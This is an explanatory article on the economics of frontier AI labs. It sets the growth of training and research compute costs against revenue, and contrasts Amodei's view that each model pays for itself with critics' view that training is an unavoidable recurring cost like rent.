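# Why Frontier AI Labs Keep Paying More for Training, and How Their Losses Differ from Amazon's

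## What frontier training costs and why the bill has grown

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its time, and a frontier lab is a company that builds such models. The best known are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, Anthropic, which makes Claude, and Google DeepMind. They earn money by selling access to their models, through monthly subscriptions and fees based on how much text a customer's software sends and receives. They also spend money continually to develop the models that will replace the ones on sale. This spending has grown so fast that OpenAI and Anthropic have both lost money in years when their sales were multiplying. Investors and economists disagree about how worrying this is, and much of the disagreement is about what the money buys and when a lab has to spend it.

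### The basic terms

Training sets a language model's parameters, the billions of adjustable numbers it contains. In the main stage, pretraining, computers adjust them until the model predicts text well. In reinforcement learning, which comes next, the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and software changes the parameters to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), lists solving science problems and writing code among the things models learn at this stage. Engineers measure training runs in floating-point operations, which are single additions or multiplications. Large runs now take around 10²⁶ operations, a one followed by 26 zeros.

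Inference means running the finished model to answer users. Each answer uses a little computing, so the lab's inference cost rises with use. Research compute is a broader term than training and covers all the computing used to develop models: the final runs that produce a product, the tuning afterwards, and the experiments and failed runs.

An income statement sets a company's revenue against its costs for some period. This one belongs to an invented lab:

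| | $ million |
|---|---|
| Revenue | 100 |
| Inference for customers | −40 |
| Gross profit | 60 |
| Research compute | −70 |
| Staff | −25 |
| Marketing, offices and other costs | −15 |
| Operating loss | −50 |
| Paper loss on securities | −30 |
| Net loss | −80 |

The lab's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of serving customers, is 60%. Companies usually leave training out of that cost, so a lab can have a healthy gross margin and a large loss in the same year. The operating loss counts all running costs, including research. The net loss can also include items that involve no payment, such as a change in the value of securities the company has issued. Companies often publish an adjusted operating figure too, which leaves out costs they choose. If $20 million of this lab's staff cost was pay in shares, it could report an adjusted operating loss of $30 million.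 The same year can therefore be correctly reported as a gross profit of $60 million, an adjusted operating loss of $30 million, an operating loss of $50 million or a net loss of $80 million.

### What goes into the cost of a model

Cost estimates for individual models come mostly from outsiders, because labs keep the details private. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) at Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the inputs to AI development, made the standard early estimates in *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?*, which covered up to 45 models and used three methods.

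Their main method treats the chips as equipment that wears out. They multiplied the chip-hours in the final run by the depreciated cost of a chip-hour, added 23% for the networking that connects the cluster, and added the cost of electricity. A simpler method multiplies the same chip-hours by the price of renting chips from a cloud company. Its estimates are about twice as high on average, and they are too high for many models because the developers often owned their hardware. For four models (GPT-3, GPT-4, Google's Gemini Ultra and Meta's OPT-175B), the group also counted the cost of supporting experiments and the pay of the research staff.

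This last calculation comes closest to the full cost of development. Chips, servers and the connections between them made up 47–67% of it, staff (including their shares in the company) 29–49%, and energy only 2–6%. The low share for energy fits what is known about data centers. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts a typical one-gigawatt site at $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to operate, with servers accounting for 60% of the total cost of ownership. Ten years of operation would therefore cost less than a quarter of the initial outlay. High-bandwidth memory rose from 52% of chip component costs in early 2024 to 63% two years later.

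Computing also accounts for much of a company's total spending. Using projections that The Information reported in December 2025, Epoch AI put Anthropic's expenses for that year at about $9.7 billion, including $4.1 billion for training and $2.7 billion for inference. That left about $2.9 billion for salaries, marketing and everything else.

A lab pays nearly all of a model's development cost before the model earns anything. This includes researchers, rented or purchased chips, experiments, failed runs, the final training run, and testing. If nobody wants the model, the lab cannot recover that money. Inference costs mostly rise and fall with sales, although a lab may have signed a take-or-pay contract, which requires it to pay for computing capacity whether or not it uses it.

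The invented lab shows why this difference in timing matters. Suppose its sales double at the same prices while development spending stays the same. Inference costs rise to 80 and gross profit to 120, so the operating loss of 50 becomes a profit of 10. If the lab also doubles its research compute to 140 that year to develop the next model, it instead has an operating loss of 60, which is larger than before even though sales have doubled.

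### How fast the cost grew

Using their main method, Cottier and colleagues estimate that the cost of a frontier model's final training run grew by a factor of 2.4 a year from 2016 (95% confidence interval 2.0 to 3.1). Using rental prices, they estimate a factor of 2.6. They projected that the largest runs would cost more than a billion dollars by 2027. The number of operations rose faster than the cost because a dollar buys more computation every year. Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, and lists xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations.

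Those figures cover single training runs. Total spending on compute, including inference and experiments, has recently grown faster than the 2.4 times a year in the 2024 study. Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at just under $10 billion for July to September 2026. That is an annual rate of nearly $40 billion, about ninety times the $433 million the company spent in all of 2023. By the same measure, OpenAI's spending has tripled each year, and Epoch AI reports that the company committed to about $50 billion of compute for 2026, roughly triple the year before.

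Much of this growth is in inference, which brings in revenue as it runs, so the fourfold rate is not the growth rate of training. There is less public evidence on how much of the money goes to developing models, and how much of that goes to the training runs that produce released models.

### Experiments and final runs

The best-documented case is OpenAI in 2024. Epoch AI based its estimate on documents that OpenAI shared with investors that September and that journalists saw. The documents listed $3 billion for training compute, $1.8 billion for inference, and $1 billion for research compute after amortization over "multiple years", which means that OpenAI spread the expense over several years of accounts. Epoch assumed a two-year spread, so it estimated $2 billion of research compute in 2024. Adding training compute brings the total for research and development to $5 billion.

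Epoch then estimated the cost of the final training runs for the models of that period, including GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and the video generator Sora Turbo. For GPT-4.5 it assumed a cluster of 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, a run of 90 to 165 days, and a price of $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. Multiplying the low ends gives about $130 million, and multiplying the high ends gives about $1.2 billion. Epoch's central estimate for all the final runs together was about $500 million, a tenth of the $5 billion. Even if GPT-4.5's final run had cost $1.2 billion, most of the $5 billion would have gone elsewhere.

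It went to experiments at various scales, generating artificial training data, basic research, and models that OpenAI never released. The tenth is a rough figure because nobody outside the company knows how OpenAI separates "training" from "research", and the investor documents contained projections for the last months of the year.

Two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, had to publish their research spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) compared those disclosures with estimates of the cost of training the companies' released models. Final runs made up 22.6% of MiniMax's $141 million in research compute spending and 12.3% of Z.ai's $216 million. The equivalent share for OpenAI is 9.6%.

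Companies behind the frontier might devote a larger share to final runs, since they can copy what already works and skip many experiments. MiniMax fits that expectation, but Z.ai does not. MiniMax's figure depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, and without the Hailuo family its share drops to about 12%. Denain and Wu do not think three companies are enough to settle the point, but in all three, development consisted mostly of finding out what to train.

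This is why research spending can climb while individual runs stay the same size or shrink. OpenAI used to increase training compute about a hundredfold with each whole-numbered GPT generation, but Epoch AI notes that GPT-5 took less training compute than GPT-4.5. Epoch did not expect this to last, given how much computing power had become available relative to the size of the runs.

Anthropic has been more open about this than most labs. In early 2025 it told the writer Ethan Mollick, in a message that the programmer Simon Willison quoted, that Claude 3.7 Sonnet took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train and cost a few tens of millions of dollars, though future models would be much bigger. In December 2026 Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that had advanced the frontier, were still under 10²⁶, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares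 Claude training with OpenAI's*. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said the same that day and added that outsiders had generally overestimated the company's training compute, according to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家.

*backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong post, points out that the figure includes reinforcement learning. But the statement is qualified by "most", and Vladimir Nesov, commenting on the post, observed that it is consistent with larger runs for Anthropic's biggest models. Nesov guessed that a run planned for 2027 might take about 1.5 × 10²⁷. That is one person's estimate, but it is a reason not to conclude that big runs are over.

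A training run of 10²⁶ operations would cost about $225 million, a little over 2% of what Anthropic spent on compute in the third quarter of 2026. This estimate comes from the formula that Denain and Wu used, which divides the operations by the chip's peak speed and by the fraction of that speed achieved in practice to get chip-hours, then multiplies by the hourly price. With their H800 chip running at a quarter of peak speed and priced at $2 an hour, the run takes about 110 million chip-hours. Their ranges for speed and price give a cost between roughly $120 million and $560 million.

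This is only a rough estimate. Anthropic's chips and contracts differ from those assumed, and reinforcement learning uses chips less efficiently than pretraining, so a run with a lot of it costs more per operation. Experiments also leave chips idle between jobs and during debugging, so counting operations understates the dollar cost of research.

### Why better algorithms have not cut the bill

An algorithmic improvement is a change to a model's design, data or training procedure that achieves the same ability with fewer operations. According to IT之家, McCandlish attributed a large part of the recent gains in AI capabilities to such improvements, and not only to more computing power. Labs use the savings to train a more capable model for similar money, because their competitors are doing so too. The bill would fall if they only wanted to train last year's model again.

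Labs also spend money on the computing needed to develop better training methods. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, catalogued 36 pretraining innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, and estimated how much compute it took to develop each one. Among those that used significant resources, the compute needed doubled every year. That is slower than the three- or fourfold growth in the labs' total compute spending, and the list covers only pretraining, so these innovations can explain only part of the rising bill.

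More productive researchers push in the same direction. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which

progress ∝ labor^0.55 × compute^0.45.

Labor here includes work done by AI. If it doubles while compute stays fixed, progress rises by a factor of only 2^0.55, or about 1.46, because there isn't enough compute to test all the new ideas. Each additional dollar of compute also produces 46% more progress, so the lab has a reason to buy more until compute has doubled too. Tadepalli argues that Anthropic did this. The evaluation group METR had attributed 80% of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's research to AI, and Tadepalli's correction for the extra compute lowers that share to less than half. The exponents are a modelling assumption, though Tadepalli holds that the main result does not depend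 on them.

Epoch AI estimates that the cost of inference, or running a model, at a fixed level of performance has fallen by between 9 and 900 times a year, depending on the level. Lower prices make new uses worthwhile, and people buy so much more that total spending rises. Economists call this the Jevons paradox, after the nineteenth-century observation that more efficient steam engines led Britain to burn more coal, and Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) applies the term to AI computing. Growth in demand is at least consistent with this explanation. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) estimates that demand for tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, is growing about tenfold a year, while the capacity to serve them is growing three- to fourfold.

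When demand exceeds supply in this way, the bill depends on the price of capacity as well as the quantity. Anthropic's bill for the third quarter of 2026 included $5 billion of short-term compute commitments, which cost considerably more than the same capacity under multi-year agreements, according to the Chinese business outlet 钛媒体's *Anthropic第三季度算力及基础设施支出达99亿美元，占营收58%* (2026). Spending on compute and infrastructure equaled 58% of the company's revenue that quarter, up from 48% the previous quarter.

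## The view that each model pays for itself and losses come from growth

A lab that spends several times more on development every year is always selling a model that cost far less to develop than the one it is preparing. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues that this overlap explains the labs' losses. The Decoder quotes him as saying, "Every model is profitable, but the company is unprofitable every year." Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, has made similar remarks about his company, and some investors defend the labs' finances in the same way.

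### Amodei's example

Amodei made this argument in August 2025 on Cheeky Pint, a podcast hosted by Stripe co-founder John Collison. In his example, a lab trains a model for $100 million in 2023 and earns $200 million from it in 2024. In 2024 it also trains a second model for $1 billion, which earns $2 billion in 2025, and in 2025 it trains a third for $10 billion. Amodei left out the cost of inference to keep the arithmetic simple. The table uses his numbers through 2025, then adds two years in which models still earn twice their cost but development spending grows by only 50% a year.

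| $ billion | Earned by the model on sale | Spent on the next model | Year's result | Total since 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0 | 0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| 2024 | 0.2 | 1 | −0.8 | −0.9 |
| 2025 | 2 | 10 | −8 | −8.9 |
| 2026 | 20 | 15 | +5 | −3.9 |
| 2027 | 30 | 22.5 | +7.5 | +3.6 |

Amodei suggested thinking of every model as a company. While the lab earns money from one company, it is founding another that needs ten times as much capital. Venture investors expect a start-up to lose money before it makes any, and the lab repeats that cycle at a larger scale with each model. He compared this to a drug company that develops one drug, uses its success to develop ten, and then develops a hundred, though he granted that real drug companies do not grow like that.

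By the end of 2025 this lab has lost $8.9 billion in total. Its first two models earned a combined $1.1 billion after development costs, so the whole deficit comes from the $10 billion it has just spent on a model that is not yet on sale. The lab was never in much trouble if that model sells as well as the others, but if it sells badly, the profit from the first two will do little to offset the loss.

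### The rule behind the example

A short formula covers every case of this kind. Call the development cost of the model on sale C. The payback ratio, m, is the gross profit that the model earns over its life divided by C. The cost growth factor, g, is the cost of the next model divided by C. If each model earns all its money in the year after the lab develops it, the lab takes in mC that year and spends gC on the successor:

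year's result = mC − gC = C(m − g)

A model pays for itself when m is above 1, but the lab makes a profit only when m is above g. With an m of 2 and a g of 10, the lab loses eight times the cost of the model it is selling. If g drops to 1.5 after the $10 billion model, the lab makes 10 × (2 − 1.5), or $5 billion, in 2026. If g had stayed at 10, the lab would have spent $100 billion on training that year and lost $80 billion. The models are equally good investments in both cases. The argument depends on training costs growing more slowly than models pay back, not on labs ever stopping training. The formula leaves out marketing, offices and other overheads, which would lower the result.

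The cost of inference matters more than the first example suggests. Amodei included it in February 2026, when the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked him how the labs would ever make money (*Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*). In this example, a $1 billion model brings in $4 billion of revenue and costs $1 billion to run. Its gross profit is $3 billion, so m is 3, and $2 billion remains after its development cost. The lab is meanwhile spending $10 billion on the successor, so even with the $3 billion gross profit it loses $7 billion.

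Revenue of twice the development cost, as in the 2025 example, gives an m of 2 only if running the model costs nothing. At a 75% gross margin, m would be 1.5, and at 50% it would be 1, the break-even point. Clouded Judgement's *In Defense of Model Lab Profitability* (2026), an essay in a newsletter about cloud software, cites a report that Anthropic's gross margin was −94% in 2024 and that the company was aiming for about 40% in 2025. At 40%, revenue of twice the cost gives an m of 0.8. At −94%, every sale adds to the loss. Amodei's first example, which he called a cartoon, is therefore not a history of Anthropic, even though it uses dates.

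### The same argument in computing capacity

Amodei also gave Patel an example that starts from the computing a lab buys. Suppose a lab spends $100 billion a year on computing, half for inference and half for training, and the inference half supports $150 billion of revenue. Its gross profit is $100 billion, so after $50 billion of training costs it makes $50 billion. In the formula, m is 2, and g is 1 because costs have stopped growing.

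With a 50% gross margin, the inference half would bring in only $100 billion, just enough to pay for all the computing. More generally, a lab whose fleet of chips stays the same size breaks even when the share it devotes to training equals its gross margin. Amodei expects the industry to settle at a training share below the margin, which would make it profitable. He reasoned that a lab that spent everything on training would have no revenue and could not raise money, while one that spent nothing on training would fall behind and lose its customers. He used 50% as a round number. Raising the share to 70% would allow a model only 1.4 times as large, and because models improve roughly with the logarithm of the computing that goes into them, he thought the extra $20 billion would be better spent on inference or hiring engineers.

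Growth upsets this balance. Suppose the gross margin is 50% and the lab wants to use as much computing to develop a model as it will later use to run it. While the fleet stays the same size, half of it serves customers and earns enough to pay for both halves, and the other half develops the next model. Now suppose next year's fleet has to be three times as large. The half that will serve customers next year is 1.5 times the size of this year's whole fleet, so the lab needs that much computing for development now, plus the half fleet already serving customers. It has to rent the extra computing. It then pays for two fleets with revenue that covers one, so its loss equals its revenue. Once the fleet stops growing, the lab breaks even again at the same prices and margin.

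A lab in this position can also break even while growing, if its gross margin is high enough. Since it spends as much on running a model as it spent on developing it, m equals the gross margin divided by one minus the gross margin. Setting m equal to g gives a break-even margin of g/(1 + g), which is 50% for a constant fleet, 75% for one that triples and 91% for one that grows tenfold. Few businesses have a gross margin of 91%, so losses are nearly unavoidable if costs grow tenfold a year. If costs triple, the labs' prices and efficiency could determine whether they break even.

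### What Altman has claimed

At a dinner with reporters in August 2025, Altman said that OpenAI was profitable on inference and added, "If we didn't pay for training, we'd be a very profitable company," according to Axios' *Sam Altman* (2025). This sets g to zero in the formula and leaves mC, which is positive whenever customers pay more than it costs to serve them, even if the model never earns back its development cost. So the remark is about OpenAI's gross margin and doesn't show whether the models pay for themselves. Altman also made the bolder claim that evening that OpenAI could "probably" run at a profit and still stay ahead if it needed to, but Axios reports no figures to support it.

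Altman's comments on the Big Technology Podcast that December are closer to Amodei's argument because they are about growth. Search Engine Journal's *Sam Altman Explains OpenAI's Bet On Profitability* quotes him as saying that OpenAI would make a profit "way, way earlier" if its training costs were not growing so much. He expected inference to take up a growing share of the computing fleet until inference revenue exceeded training costs.

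OpenAI did not expect this to happen soon. *OpenAI says it plans to report stunning annual losses through 2028* (Smith, 2025) reports that in November 2025 the company was forecasting large losses every year through 2028 and a big profit in 2030. *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026) reports an operating loss of more than $10.9 billion for the third quarter of 2026, up from $10.1 billion in the second, although revenue had grown by around 50%. These losses are consistent with the forecast, but they would also be consistent with models that never earn back their costs.

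### Why costs might stop outrunning revenue

The view depends on g coming down. Amodei expects this mainly because the economy is finite. He told Patel that computing was growing about threefold a year, while he thought AI might raise economic growth to 10 or 20% a year. Spending on computing cannot keep tripling for long in an economy growing at that rate. Once the tripling ends, he said, algorithms would keep improving, but each model would cost about as much to train as the one before.

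The reasoning is sound, but the limit is high. By Amodei's rough figures, the industry might be building 300 gigawatts of computing in 2029, at $10 billion to $15 billion a year per gigawatt, or $3 trillion to $4.5 trillion a year. Investors would have to finance a great deal of growth before the size of the economy stopped it. Diminishing returns might slow spending earlier, since they give a single lab a reason to stop raising its training budget long before the industry reaches that limit.

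The view also depends on m not falling much as models get more expensive. Amodei told Collison that when a lab spends ten times more and its model goes from the level of a smart undergraduate to that of a smart PhD student, a pharmaceutical company will often say the new model is worth about ten times as much. Anthropic's sales had grown at a similar pace. Amodei told Patel that they went from nothing to $100 million in 2023, $1 billion in 2024, and $9 billion or $10 billion in 2025.

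But m stays constant only if gross profit grows as fast as development costs grew the year before. In October 2026, after Anthropic filed its prospectus for a stock market listing, *Is Anthropic Worth $2 Trillion?* (Armstrong, 2026) noted that the company's growth had slowed from 144% in the second quarter to about 45% in the third. Growth of 45% a quarter compounds to about 4.4-fold over a year. If a lab had just spent ten times as much on its new model as on the previous one, that growth would cut m from 2 to about 0.9, and the new model would lose money. *AI Models as Standalone P&Ls* (2026) notes more generally that Amodei's example assumes customers will keep paying enough for each improvement to maintain the twofold return.

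Amodei's other argument for m is that few companies can afford to compete. He expects three or four, as in cloud computing, and he mentioned the Cournot model, in which a few firms each choose how much to supply, taking the others' output as given, and prices stay above cost. He also thinks AI models differ from one another more than cloud services do, which gives customers a reason not to switch to the cheapest.

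### How long a model has to earn

Software investors often ask how many months of gross profit a company needs to recover the cost of winning a customer. Under 12 months is excellent and up to 24 is good. Clouded Judgement applies the same test to the full cost of training a model and reports, from private data, that the labs' payback periods are not very different from those of cloud software companies. Its author works at Altimeter, which has invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic.

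If a model earns steadily, m is the length of its commercial life divided by its payback period. Amodei's first example, where a model earns twice its cost in a year, implies a payback period of six months. When Collison suggested nine to twelve months for real models, Amodei would not confirm a figure and said only that the business looked "very viable" model by model.

The essay argues that payback is getting quicker, giving the example of a lab that recovers the cost of a model in six months on revenue of $1 billion. The next model costs four times as much, but by then revenue is $3 billion. A reader pointed out in the comments that the payback period in this example gets longer, from six months to eight. Payback gets quicker only if revenue grows by a larger factor than cost. According to the essay, training costs rise three- to fivefold per generation and revenue is "roughly doubling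 (or more)" each year, so if a generation lasts a year, payback may well be getting slower. The essay's argument also relies on better training methods, but these have not lowered the labs' bills so far.

Its best argument is that labs keep earning revenue from old models by moving them to a cheaper tier when a new one comes out. The essay says Anthropic relied on Claude 3.5 Sonnet for well over a year. Anthropic's prospectus suggests that this has changed. Versions released in the six months up to the end of September 2026 produced more than 80% of third-quarter revenue, according to Armstrong, who concludes that a frontier model is an asset with a six-month half-life. Azhar (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 in seven charts*, reads the same disclosure as a sign that new models trigger growth.

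The half-life is a loose inference, because the older models' share of revenue would have shrunk even if their sales had held steady. Armstrong's growth figures imply revenue of about $4.8 billion in the first quarter, all of it from models released by the end of March. Two quarters later, those models brought in less than a fifth of $16.8 billion, or at most about $3.4 billion. Their revenue therefore fell by at least 29% in half a year, and possibly by much more. Many of their customers have probably moved to newer Claude models, so Anthropic kept the revenue, but if each model is treated as a company, that revenue belongs to the newer model. A model with a nine-month payback period whose sales ended after six months would recover only two thirds of its cost.

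Estimates for individual models are scarce. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI earned $6 billion in revenue while GPT-5 was its flagship model, from August to December 2025, and spent $4 billion of it on inference, before any other costs.

### What happens if progress stalls

Amodei described two ways the growth could end. In one, models reach a size that labs cannot exceed, and the lab becomes a large and very profitable business. In the other, models stop improving, and the lab takes a one-time loss on its last round of spending and returns to its previous scale.

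In his example, that could mean a $10 billion model that is no better than the $1 billion one. If the lab stopped training and kept selling the older model for $2 billion a year, it would need about four and a half years to make up its $8.9 billion deficit, assuming the price held. Patel objected that a lab without a new model would have about two months of profit before its margins disappeared, because customers pay extra only for something better than the alternatives. *AI Models as Standalone P&Ls* raises the same problem with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. These might match a $10 billion model within six months.

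An industry-wide stall would hurt a lab less than falling behind alone. If nobody could make or pay for a better model, no newer model would displace those on sale, and every lab would save its training bill. But open-weight developers would still catch up, because the frontier would have stopped advancing. Profits would then depend on the differences between models and the small number of sellers that Amodei counts on.

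A lab's losses would also depend on how much computing it had ordered in advance. Amodei told Patel that if he bought $1 trillion a year of computing for the end of 2027 and revenue came to $800 billion, nothing could save Anthropic from bankruptcy. He said he was therefore buying less than the most optimistic forecast would justify. Altman similarly said on the Big Technology Podcast that doubts about OpenAI's spending would be reasonable if it had a lot of computing that it could not sell at a profit, but that so far it had always had too little.

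## The view that training is a running cost no lab can stop paying

A harsher reading of the losses starts from Patel's objection to Amodei that a lab without a new model would have about two months of profit left. Amodei treats each model as a small company that the lab founds, pays for once and then collects from. His critics think training is more like a shop's rent, which must be paid again every month for the shop to keep trading. A shopkeeper who left rent out of the books could report a large profit that wasn't real.

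### Why training resembles rent

Ed Zitron, a newsletter writer, is the best-known holder of this view. In *Why Are We Still Doing This?* (March 2026), he called training "as common (and necessary) a cost" for a lab as inference, and one that is "never going away." His reporting made OpenAI's audited accounts for 2025 public, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*.

A model can no longer command a premium price once rivals release a better one, even though it works as well as before. A lab that skips a generation therefore has fewer and fewer customers who will pay much for its old model. If that is right, much of the training budget only maintains revenue that the lab already has.

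Some evidence suggests that customers respond to relative quality. Anthropic passed OpenAI in business customers in April 2026, according to data from the payments company Ramp cited in Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026), though that could reflect new customers as much as switching. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributed Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter partly to a period when its models compared less well with OpenAI's. By his reading of the prospectus, Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals unless it can "close the loop", meaning that its AI systems do the work of improving their successors. Prospectuses are meant to emphasize risks, but this expectation suggests that Anthropic could not rely on its existing models.

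Amodei accepts nearly all of this. But a shop can pay rent every year and still make money, so comparing training to rent doesn't refute his claim that the labs will be profitable once training costs stop multiplying.

Zitron's conclusion that the labs can't make money also depends on his claim, in *Anthropic's "Profitability" Swindle* (May 2026), that costs rise linearly with revenue and "will continue to do so in perpetuity." We can check this claim against Anthropic's prospectus, using The Register's summary as quoted by Tsai (2026) in *Anthropic S-1*. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic had revenue of $16.3 billion and an operating loss of $693 million, compared with revenue of $1.2 billion and an operating loss of $2.1 billion a year earlier. Operating costs therefore grew fivefold, from about $3.3 billion to $17 billion, while revenue grew almost fourteenfold. As a result, the cost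 of each dollar of revenue fell from about $2.75 to $1.04.

Anthropic had begun renting computing from SpaceX for $1.25 billion a month, with a reduced fee in May and June. Zitron thought this discount had produced the second-quarter profit that the Wall Street Journal had just reported, and Prof G Media's *How Unprofitable Is AI Really* makes the same argument. The discount must have helped, but it can't explain all of the improvement, because the full fee applied from July and Mowshowitz gives an adjusted operating margin of 11% for the third quarter.

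Zitron also guessed, without offering evidence, that Anthropic had cut back on training to free up chips for customers. But any lab could do this, and outsiders would have trouble telling whether a better quarter came from an improved business or from postponed training.

### Margins that leave training out

Zitron calls leaving training out of gross margins "an act of deception." He argues that training belongs with the raw materials, parts and direct labor that a manufacturer's gross margin includes. He was responding to a report in The Information that Anthropic had projected gross margins above 70% by 2027, and OpenAI at least 70% by 2029. Anthropic seems to have passed its target early. *Anthropic expects a second adjusted profit as its IPO nears* (Dina, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that the company's gross margin was above 80%, before training costs and the revenue it shares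 with partners such as Amazon.

Training is more like rent than raw materials. A carmaker needs more steel for every extra car, but a lab can add a customer without doing more training. A shop's gross margin normally leaves out rent. Counting research compute as a cost of sales lowers the invented lab's gross margin from 60% to −10%. If sales double and research spending stays the same, the usual margin is still 60%, but the margin that includes research rises to 25%.

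An investor needs the usual margin to judge whether another customer helps, and the margin after training costs to judge whether the lab has enough customers yet. Convention decides where training appears in the accounts, but Zitron has the better argument on the factual question of whether the cost recurs every year. Comparing a lab's 80% margin with a software company's 80% leaves out the lab's far bigger training bill.

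Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure, for development as well as for customers, was 58% of its revenue in the third quarter of 2026. That leaves a margin of about 42%, half the advertised figure, and Anthropic still has to pay partners, staff and marketing out of it. The same calculation for 2025 gives about −50%, using Epoch AI's estimate of $6.8 billion for training and inference and the $4.5 billion of revenue that The Information reported. These are estimates from different sources, but the gap between the two years is too large for that to explain.

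Zitron also doubts that the labs make money on inference. He writes that a customer with a $20 Claude subscription could use as much as $163 of computing in a month, which would cost Anthropic about $101 at the 38% gross margin then reported. He thinks the company would have to raise the price by at least 300%, and that most consumers would leave if it did. But $163 is what a very heavy user could consume, and a gross margin above 80% across the business would be hard to reach if many subscribers used that much. The rent argument would hold even if every subscription were profitable.

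### What a lab would collect if it stopped

Companies sometimes "harvest" a product, meaning they stop investing in it and collect what it earns until the customers have gone. A lab that harvested its models would lay off most of its researchers, give up its development chips or use them to serve customers, and keep selling its existing models.

Suppose its models earn $20 billion of gross profit a year, and that this halves every six months once training ends. After t years the lab is earning at a rate of 20 × 2^(−2t) billion dollars a year. Adding that up over all future time gives

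total = annual gross profit × half-life in years ÷ ln 2 = 20 × 0.5 ÷ 0.693 ≈ $14.4 billion.

The lab's total future gross profit is less than it was earning in a single year. The lab makes about $10.8 billion of it in the first year, $2.7 billion in the second and $0.7 billion in the third.

If the lab had been spending $25 billion a year on training, it was losing $5 billion before other costs. In the year after it stops, it reports a $10.8 billion profit on the same basis. That would probably be the best result in its history, but it would come from winding up the business. Altman's remark that OpenAI would be very profitable if it didn't pay for training can therefore be accurate about one year's sales, but a lab that stopped training couldn't sustain that profit.

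Investors are plainly not paying for a harvest. The $14.4 billion is about 1% of the $1.5 trillion at which Anthropic's November 2026 share sale valued the company (Oreskovic, 2026, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*), and 1.7% of the $852 billion at which investors valued OpenAI in March (Slashdot, 2026, *Anthropic Files to Go Public*).

Anthropic earns much more than the $20 billion in the example. Its third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion, at an 80% gross margin, works out to about $54 billion a year in gross profit before the partners' share. The table shows the total harvest for both starting points if customers leave more slowly.

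| Time for gross profit to halve | Harvest from $20 billion a year | Harvest from $54 billion a year |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | $14 billion | $39 billion |
| 1 year | $29 billion | $78 billion |
| 2 years | $58 billion | $156 billion |
| 5 years | $144 billion | $390 billion |

Even with a five-year half-life, Anthropic's harvest would be worth about a quarter of its price. Some of the rest is cash. Mowshowitz counts $131 billion on hand before the offering, and Oreskovic reports that the sale raised about $79 billion. But most of the price depends on models that Anthropic hasn't built yet. The same is true to some degree of any fast-growing company, so it doesn't prove that the shares are overpriced. It does mean that shareholders will bear the future training bills as well as share in the future revenue. Phillips (2026), in *Anthropic is public, now comes the hard part*, expects them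 to watch for signs that the business can run without constant new capital from investors and vendors.

A real harvest might bring in less than the table shows, because labs order computing years ahead. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's compute commitments at roughly $800 billion. If the company stopped training and could neither cancel nor resell a tenth of that, it would owe $80 billion, twice what the six-month harvest would earn.

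The sum also explains why a lab would keep going on very thin profits. An investor who wants a 10% annual return would pay about $14 billion for a business that reliably makes $1.4 billion a year. So the lab in the example does better by continuing as long as it can keep its gross profit at $20 billion by spending less than about $18.6 billion a year on training. How much it has to spend depends on what its rivals spend. If they triple their budgets, a lab that only doubles its own may lose ground, so spending that looks like growth in its accounts may only maintain its position.

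Not all training spending can be a running cost, at least so far. Oreskovic reports that Anthropic's revenue was $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, up from $2.5 billion in the same period of 2025. The company's development spending in between was therefore doing more than keeping existing customers.

### How quickly customers would leave

The example's result depends mostly on the assumed six-month half-life, and nobody knows the true figure. A lab could measure it by stopping training, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all kept training so far.

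Revenue might fade slowly for ordinary reasons. People stick with a chatbot they know. A company that has built its software around one model has to test everything again before switching, and it may prefer a supplier whose name its own customers recognize. Rolfes (2026), in *Anthropic*, a research note from the data company PitchBook, estimates that Anthropic's net revenue retention is 140%, which means that customers who were there a year earlier now spend 40% more. But these customers were getting new models throughout the year, so the figure is weak evidence of how long they would stay if Claude stopped improving.

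Rolfes himself, interviewed in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, lists lock-in among the hurdles still ahead. Anthropic has to become so embedded in its customers' operations that leaving would be almost impossible. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic fell somewhat behind for a few months and its growth slowed, but revenue still rose by 45%. That is a weak test of lock-in, because Anthropic was releasing new models throughout.

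Instead of stopping, a lab could give up the frontier and train cheaper models using methods that others had already worked out. The research budgets of MiniMax and Z.ai show that a follower can spend very little compared with OpenAI. A follower's earnings are harder to estimate, because it competes with open-weight models that anyone can run. Suppose the lab in the example kept a tenth of its $20 billion by spending $1 billion a year on training. The remaining $1 billion a year would be worth about $10 billion to the same investor, who wants a 10% return. That is better than nothing, but a small fraction of what investors paid.

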